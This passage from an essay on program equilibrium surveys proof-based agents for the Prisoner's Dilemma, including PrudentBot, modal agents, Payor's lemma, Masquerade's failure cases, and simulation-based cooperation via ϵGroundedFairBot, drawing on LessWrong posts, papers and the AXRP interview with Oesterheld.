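This restriction makes the agents much easier to analyse. Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas of two modal agents fully determine how they play against each other. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, both from the group, wrote a program that calculates the result without searching through proofs. According to orthonormal, the group found nothing better than Masquerade until it had this program.

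The agent they found is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition serves the same purpose as Masquerade's sanity check. The second still uses the substitution from Part III, since it concerns what the opponent would do if it read DefectBot's code. PrudentBot does not need to calculate payoffs or rank masks, so an opponent has much less to prove about it. However, PrudentBot applies only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas orthonormal had hoped to extend Masquerade to games in general.

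PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector, assuming that PA proves only truths. It defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second condition by cooperating with DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's move depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates. Each program therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does, as with a pair of FairBots. This improves on Masquerade, which cooperates with the more elaborate FairBot but not with the original, which searches only for proofs in PA.

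For PrudentBot to cooperate with a copy of itself, PA+1 must prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this because it proves that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would have the same fault that broke the first Masquerade and would defect against its copy.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot only if it considers how its opponent treats other programs. Some third party like DefectBot is therefore necessary, even though the reference to it may look like one of the special rules that orthonormal wanted to avoid. Suppose that an agent considers only whether its opponent provably cooperates with it, and that PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA can then also prove that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent cannot distinguish FairBot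 from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too. This result strongly supports the idea behind Part III, although it applies only to agents that decide by provability.

A workshop version by LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, contrasts modal agents with earlier constructions, which reached cooperation at a Nash equilibrium only between identical or nearly identical programs. Modal agents can do so without such prior coordination. Two FairBots can cooperate even if one assumes that PA is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, because the argument they need can be carried out in PA alone.

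PrudentBots are more sensitive to differences in their proof systems. In the comments on the announcement, orthonormal explained that two of them cooperate only if each one's system for its second condition can prove the consistency of the other's system for its first. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. Using a much higher system, such as PA+100, for the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe, but the program is still impractical. Orthonormal would not have entered a proof-searching agent in a LessWrong tournament then under way, expecting it to run out of time before it found a proof of cooperation.

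### Payor's lemma

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, posted by Andrew Critch on 5 February 2023, gives another route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group of agents cooperates. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if x is provable, then x" also proves x. Payor's lemma reaches the same conclusion from a proof of a different implication, "if it is provable that 'if x is provable, then x', then x".

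In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, from 2 March 2023, Critch explains the proof by calling a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever its cooperation is provable. The assumption is that the group cooperates if its trustworthiness is provable. The proof then runs:

1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, since an "if, then" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if the group's cooperation is provable, its trustworthiness is provable.
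3. By assumption, provable trustworthiness leads to cooperation. So provable cooperation leads to cooperation, which means that the group is trustworthy.
4. The first three steps prove that the group is trustworthy, so its trustworthiness is provable.
5. By assumption, the group cooperates.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the formal version, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The usual proof of Löb's theorem constructs an extra sentence that refers to its own provability, which Payor's lemma doesn't need. But the agents must follow a different rule, in which each cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy.

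The new rule may be less of a departure than it first seemed. Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, described five related designs on 21 March and later added that their core mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". On 9 March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would imply its opponent's. According to the title of a July follow-up, this was just the original FairBot. The two rules do coincide. If the new bot cooperates, it has found a proof of this implication. PA can prove that this proof exists, and hence that the bot's cooperation is provable. Together with the implication, this gives a proof that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's condition. Conversely, a proof that the opponent cooperates immediately gives the implication,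 which is the new bot's condition.

Payor's lemma may matter more for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (8 November 2025), Demski argued that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because small differences in proof strength can destroy it, even when an agent is confident that both proof systems are sound. Löb's theorem does not carry over well to uncertain beliefs, and Demski thought Payor's lemma had better prospects.

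*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (Kumar, 28 November 2023) had offered a version in which the group cooperates if the evidence for its cooperation exceeds every member's threshold. The derivation treats probability 1 as equivalent to provability. A commenter objected that the underlying logic has a counterexample, a sentence stating that its own probability is below 1. The logic must assign this sentence probability 1, yet the sentence is neither true nor provable. Kumar later called the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Payor’s Lemma*, last edited on 4 May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalization as only a possibility.

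## Cases the repaired agent handles badly or leaves open

The repaired Masquerade plays only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one pair of moves that both players prefer to mutual defection. For other games, orthonormal planned a version that would try every constant mask and every FairBot-like mask. A FairBot-like mask does its part in an outcome that both players prefer to some Nash equilibrium, but makes its equilibrium move if the opponent does not reciprocate. Many games have several such outcomes, and the players may prefer different ones.

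### Agents with different favourite deals

For illustration, take a Prisoner's Dilemma with two ways to cooperate, a and b. Each cell gives X's payoff and then Y's.

| | Y plays a | Y plays b | Y defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays a | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| X plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| X defects | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best reply to every move, so the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. Both would do better if they both played a or both played b, but X prefers a and Y prefers b.

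Suppose X and Y both run the Part III program. X considers a mask that plays a if it deduces that Y plays a, and otherwise defects. Against this mask, Y gets 2 by playing a, 0 by playing b and 1 by defecting. Y therefore plays a, and X gets 3. No mask does better, so X chooses this one. By the same reasoning, Y chooses a mask that plays b. To pass its sanity check, X must now prove that Y plays a against X's real code. But Y will only play b or defect, so there is no such proof, and Y's check fails for the same reason. Both defect and get 1, although each would have settled for 2 against the other's mask.

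A commenter objected that a lower-ranked mask might pass the sanity check and still beat the equilibrium. Orthonormal acknowledged the problem in a footnote to Part III, but saw a trade-off. An agent that never settles for less misses workable deals with stubborn opponents, while one that settles too easily gets worse terms from flexible opponents.

Even the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a bargaining game if programs can randomize. Suppose Y offers to cooperate 99% of the time if X always cooperates. On the earlier 0-to-3 scale, X would average 1.98 and Y 2.01. According to orthonormal, the Part III program refuses if Y would have cooperated fully had that been the only way to get X to cooperate. Refusing leaves X with 1, but a program that accepted such offers would give every opponent a reason to make them.

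A commenter under Part II described programs that do find compromises. Two players each choose how much to contribute to a shared good, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Each program contains a function that sets the most it will contribute in return for each possible contribution by the other, and it makes the largest contribution that both functions allow. The commenter reported a proof that, under a strong form of Nash equilibrium, the resulting outcomes are exactly the efficient ones that both players prefer to contributing nothing. But the programs must be identical apart from their functions, so they are as fragile as CliqueBot.

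The difficulty also arises without masks. In the AXRP interview, Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that programs that compare source code can sustain very unequal deals. In one equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The more such equilibria there are, the harder it is for independent programmers to settle on the same one.

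### Roles decided by a coin

A reader of Part II asked what the various agents would do in the following game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player has every reason to choose row 1. The column player can then give the row player 2 by giving up 1. Orthonormal answered that CDT and TDT would both refuse by choosing column 2, but that updateless decision theory (UDT) would sometimes choose column 1 against a copy of itself. In UDT, a related theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

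For example, suppose a fair coin decides which of two copies chooses the row. If both accept the loss as the column player, each gets 2 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 0.5. If both refuse, each gets 0. An updateless agent therefore accepts the loss, even after the coin has made it the column player. The Part III program takes its role as given. As the column player it can get at most 0 and so refuses, although its programmer wants the highest average payoff and would prefer that it accept.

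Accepting the loss benefits X only if its opponent, Y, would do the same. Against a program that takes the 2 but never accepts the −1, X would average −0.5. To avoid this, X would have to work out what Y would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Part III has no step for this, because it varies the code that Y reads but keeps the game fixed.

Part III ends by promising a problem in which TDT "falls short of common sense", but doesn't name it. A likely candidate is the coin game, which a note to Part II announced but Part III never introduces. The game starts with a coin toss to assign the roles. Another note explains that UDT accepts worse results in some rounds for a better average.

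The planned Part IV of the series seems never to have appeared. In the 2013 announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, orthonormal's reading list for the series ends at "Part 3.75", the post with the repaired Masquerade. The announcement mentions an implementation of TDT or UDT, and an extension to bargaining games, only as hopes for later work.

### Opponents that Masquerade misjudges

Masquerade can also go wrong in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. Orthonormal's example is StupidBot, which cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA+4 proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade tries its two masks:

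- DefectBot defects against FairBot, so StupidBot defects against DefectBot. The mask earns 1.
- FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, so StupidBot cooperates with FairBot. The mask earns 2.

Against StupidBot, Masquerade picks the FairBot mask, proves that StupidBot also cooperates with Masquerade's real code, and cooperates. But StupidBot ignores how its opponents treat it, so Masquerade could have defected and got 3, as long as it still cooperated with FairBot. Masquerade cannot discover this by testing its masks, because DefectBot defects against both StupidBot and FairBot, and FairBot cooperates with both.

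A commenter suggested a simpler rival called OpportunisticBot, which works as follows:

1. Look for a short proof that the opponent cooperates. If there is one, defect.
2. Otherwise, look for a longer proof that the opponent cooperates. If there is one, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

OpportunisticBot is designed on the assumption that unconditional cooperation is easy to prove, while cooperation that depends on OpportunisticBot's own move takes longer to prove. Two copies of OpportunisticBot cooperate. If one found a short proof that the other cooperates, it would defect, and the other could then cooperate only if it had proved something false. So no short proof exists, and the longer search can confirm this by checking every possible short proof. Both copies then reach the second step, where they cooperate by Löb's theorem.

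Orthonormal replied with SlowCooperateBot, which first searches for a proof that 2 + 2 = 3 and defects if it finds one. It never finds one, so it always cooperates, but proving that the search fails requires a stronger system or a much longer proof. If OpportunisticBot's second search is the only search powerful enough to prove this, OpportunisticBot cooperates and gets 2, while Masquerade defects and gets 3.

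The commenter answered that one could design a SlowFairBot that OpportunisticBot handles correctly and Masquerade does not. Orthonormal conceded that Masquerade as written and SlowFairBot would defect against each other, and suggested stopping the comparison of masks at a lower level than the sanity check. Orthonormal still saw a difference between the two designs, because OpportunisticBot would have done better against SlowCooperateBot if it had stopped searching sooner, whereas extra proving power does not hurt Masquerade in this way.

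### Regret and fair problems

Orthonormal came up with StupidBot while looking for a definition of an optimal agent. The proposed test uses regret, which an agent has if its programmer could have improved the result with a special rule for the current opponent, such as "if the opponent is this CooperateBot, defect". FairBot has a regret against CooperateBot, and Masquerade has one against StupidBot.

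The test makes two exceptions. The first covers punishment for how an agent treats third parties. An opponent might cooperate only with agents that cooperate with DefectBot, but an agent that did so would lose to DefectBot. The special rule may therefore change only the agent's move against the current opponent. The second exception covers running out of time. Two programs may defect against each other merely because one searches for proofs in PA, when a search in PA+1 would have led both to cooperate. An agent therefore counts as optimal if stronger searches by one or both programs would remove all its regrets.

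Masquerade fails because of StupidBot. Orthonormal wondered whether Nesov's rule would help. Under this rule, an agent immediately makes any move that it proves it will not make. Orthonormal expected no agent to pass in games that involve bargaining.

A later commenter doubted that any agent could pass orthonormal's test. For every program X, the commenter argued, someone can construct an opponent Y against which a hard-wired rule would improve X's result. Adding the rule yields a better program, which can be improved the same way, without end. The commenter had not checked this argument, which concerns programs that can inspect source code, whereas orthonormal's test covers only agents that check what other agents provably do.

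Restricting the agents in this way does not remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues found that some opponents have mimics that call for a different response, but no modal agent can treat the two differently. Every modal agent, however strong its prover, therefore makes the wrong move against one of them. The 2013 announcement left open whether some other useful definition of optimality might work for modal agents.

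Orthonormal's ban on inspecting source code reflects a broader restriction to fair problems, in which only the programs' outputs affect the payoffs. This restriction excludes, for example, an opponent that lets X get its best outcome only if X is provably a causal decision theorist.

The limit is reasonable, but it still admits some odd opponents. StupidBot responds only to its opponent's output, but it uses the output from the opponent's game against FairBot. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld agreed that a fair problem should depend on an agent's behaviour but thought this condition was probably not enough. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out a circularity. Two CliqueBots with the same rule but different code cooperate with different opponents, so one must choose which opponents to compare them on before deciding whether they behave alike.

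### Copies outside the opponent's input

A commenter on Part III objected to the tournament itself because it gives X a world already divided into X, other agents and inert matter. The real world does not divide so cleanly, and the commenter wanted at least an explanation of how an agent could in principle recognize itself and others. Orthonormal and the commenter discussed this by email, but the commenter did not think orthonormal had found a very good answer. In a 2013 announcement, orthonormal made the related point that any natural phenomenon that does not predict an agent's moves is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that an agent should not make concessions to rocks that happen not to fall on it.

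Yudkowsky's version of TDT instead represents copies by adding a single node to the causal diagram for the result of their shared computation. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to compute 678 × 987. Someone who has inspected both machines completely may still not know the answer, but will expect both to show the same number. Yudkowsky represents this connection by drawing an arrow from the node to each display.

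He treats decisions in the same way. In his version of Newcomb's problem, an agent called Andy runs on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., simulate the copy's choice and fill the box accordingly. Andy makes the real choice at 8 a.m. One node determines both choices, so when Andy considers one-boxing, he considers a world in which the simulation one-boxes too.

The Part III program can reproduce this reasoning if the simulation belongs to Y. If the code of G contained the simulation instead, X would still calculate its payoffs by substituting each possible move for its own output, but the substitution would not change the copy of X inside G. X would therefore calculate that two-boxing pays more by the value of the clear box, whatever the copy does. The tournament avoids this case by requiring G to use only the two programs' outputs, which in effect means that whoever writes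 the rules has already identified the copies of X.

Yudkowsky's diagram can represent a copy anywhere, but someone still has to identify the copy. He gives two computations the same node if they provably produce the same output. For a predictor that is accurate but not perfect, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability. He calls this approach "somewhat ad-hoc" and does not specify how to assign probabilities to the results of computations. X doesn't need these probabilities because it plays its default move when it cannot prove what a weak predictor will do.

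Changing only Y's input also has a philosophical advantage. To evaluate a move that it will not make, a TDT agent must suppose that its computation has an output that it does not have. This supposition is mathematically false, like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168 when it is 669,186. The same difficulty arises in functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, because FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT itself recommends it.

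Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out what would happen if FDT recommended something other than what it does. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million dollars. It is also unclear what would stay fixed, since a different answer to one problem might change FDT's answers to others.

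Schwarz suggests the more ordinary supposition that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This may be false of the person who supposes it, but it is possible, since such agents could exist. Part III comes close to this proposal. A1 is an agent that one-boxes, and "P outputs 1 when it reads A1" is an ordinary fact about two programs. But this fact is about A1, not X, so X needs the sanity check to connect the two. Even when the check succeeds, X might have been able to do better, as it was against StupidBot.

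Schwarz also doubts that cooperation with a copy requires a new decision theory. A CDT agent that cared about its copy's payoff as much as its own would cooperate. Orthonormal's rules exclude this solution, because X's programmer gets nothing from a copy's winnings.

### Simulation instead of proof

Masquerade also requires very powerful proof searches. A commenter estimated that its running time would be at least exponential in the length of the two programs. The commenter also asked what agents could achieve in polynomial time. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld questioned how many real programs one can prove anything useful about, and Filan mentioned neural networks as a hard case.

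MIRI, whose workshop had led to PrudentBot, later switched from proofs to probabilistic predictions. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, this change partly solved the problem of how an agent can trust its own reasoning, but lost the cooperation that Löb's theorem had made possible.

Oesterheld's alternative is for programs to simulate each other. The obvious version would run Y against the program itself and copy Y's move, but two such programs would call each other forever. The program that Oesterheld described on AXRP, ϵGroundedFairBot, avoids the loop with a random number:

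1. With a small probability ϵ, cooperate without looking at Y.
2. Otherwise, simulate Y's move against this program and copy it.

When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies that move, so both copies cooperate in the real game. The average number of levels is about 1/ϵ, or 100 if ϵ is 0.01. With that ϵ and the earlier payoffs, an opponent that always defects would average 1.02 against this bot, compared with 2 for always cooperating. The bot would average 0.99 against the defector, less than the 1 it would get by defecting every time.

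ϵGroundedFairBot can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. Suppose that Y cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is easy, because the bot either cooperates outright or copies Y. Y therefore cooperates, and so does the bot.

The bot, however, has no equivalent of the masks. It considers only how Y responds to the bot's own code, so it cannot exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld was unsure how much this matters, because an agent has no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, but a clever programmer might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that checks how its opponent treats CooperateBot. Exploiting CooperateBot would then be risky. Filan replied that most things in an agent's environment are not agents, so it is important to tell the two apart. The commenter on Part III had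 raised the same difficulty.

PrudentBot tests the opponent against DefectBot, a solution Oesterheld considered rather "hacky". A more direct test would check whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program itself defected. But if the program does not in fact defect, this test brings back the problem of spurious counterfactuals.

Games with more players create another difficulty. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would start two more simulations, so the simulations would multiply faster than the random stops could end them. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solve this in a newer paper by using a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program stops if the first number is below ϵ. Otherwise, it removes that number and passes the rest of the sequence to its simulations, so they all stop at the same depth. Oesterheld explained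 on AXRP that equilibria of such programs can give the players any feasible payoffs that are better for each of them than the worst the others could impose.

Without shared random numbers, the players' simulations can disagree. If a player defects only rarely, one opponent's simulation may show the defection while another's does not, so the opponents may fail to punish it together. Even with shared random numbers, the players must agree on how to use them to reach a particular equilibrium.

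As of February 2026, Oesterheld knew of no full description of what programs that simulate their opponents can achieve without shared randomness. He expected that programs based on Löb's theorem can reach the full range of outcomes with shared randomness, but no one had published a proof. He also wanted to study players who see only part of each other's programs, such as a language model's prompt but not its parameters. This restriction might reduce the number of equilibria, including bad ones.

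Oesterheld also saw an unsettled philosophical question in how program equilibrium relates to decision theory. Research on program equilibrium is about what code a person outside the game should submit, which differs from the decision-theoretic question of how an agent should choose when others are already reading and predicting it. The best code to submit need not make rational choices of its own. CliqueBot, for example, only compares two pieces of text and follows its instructions.
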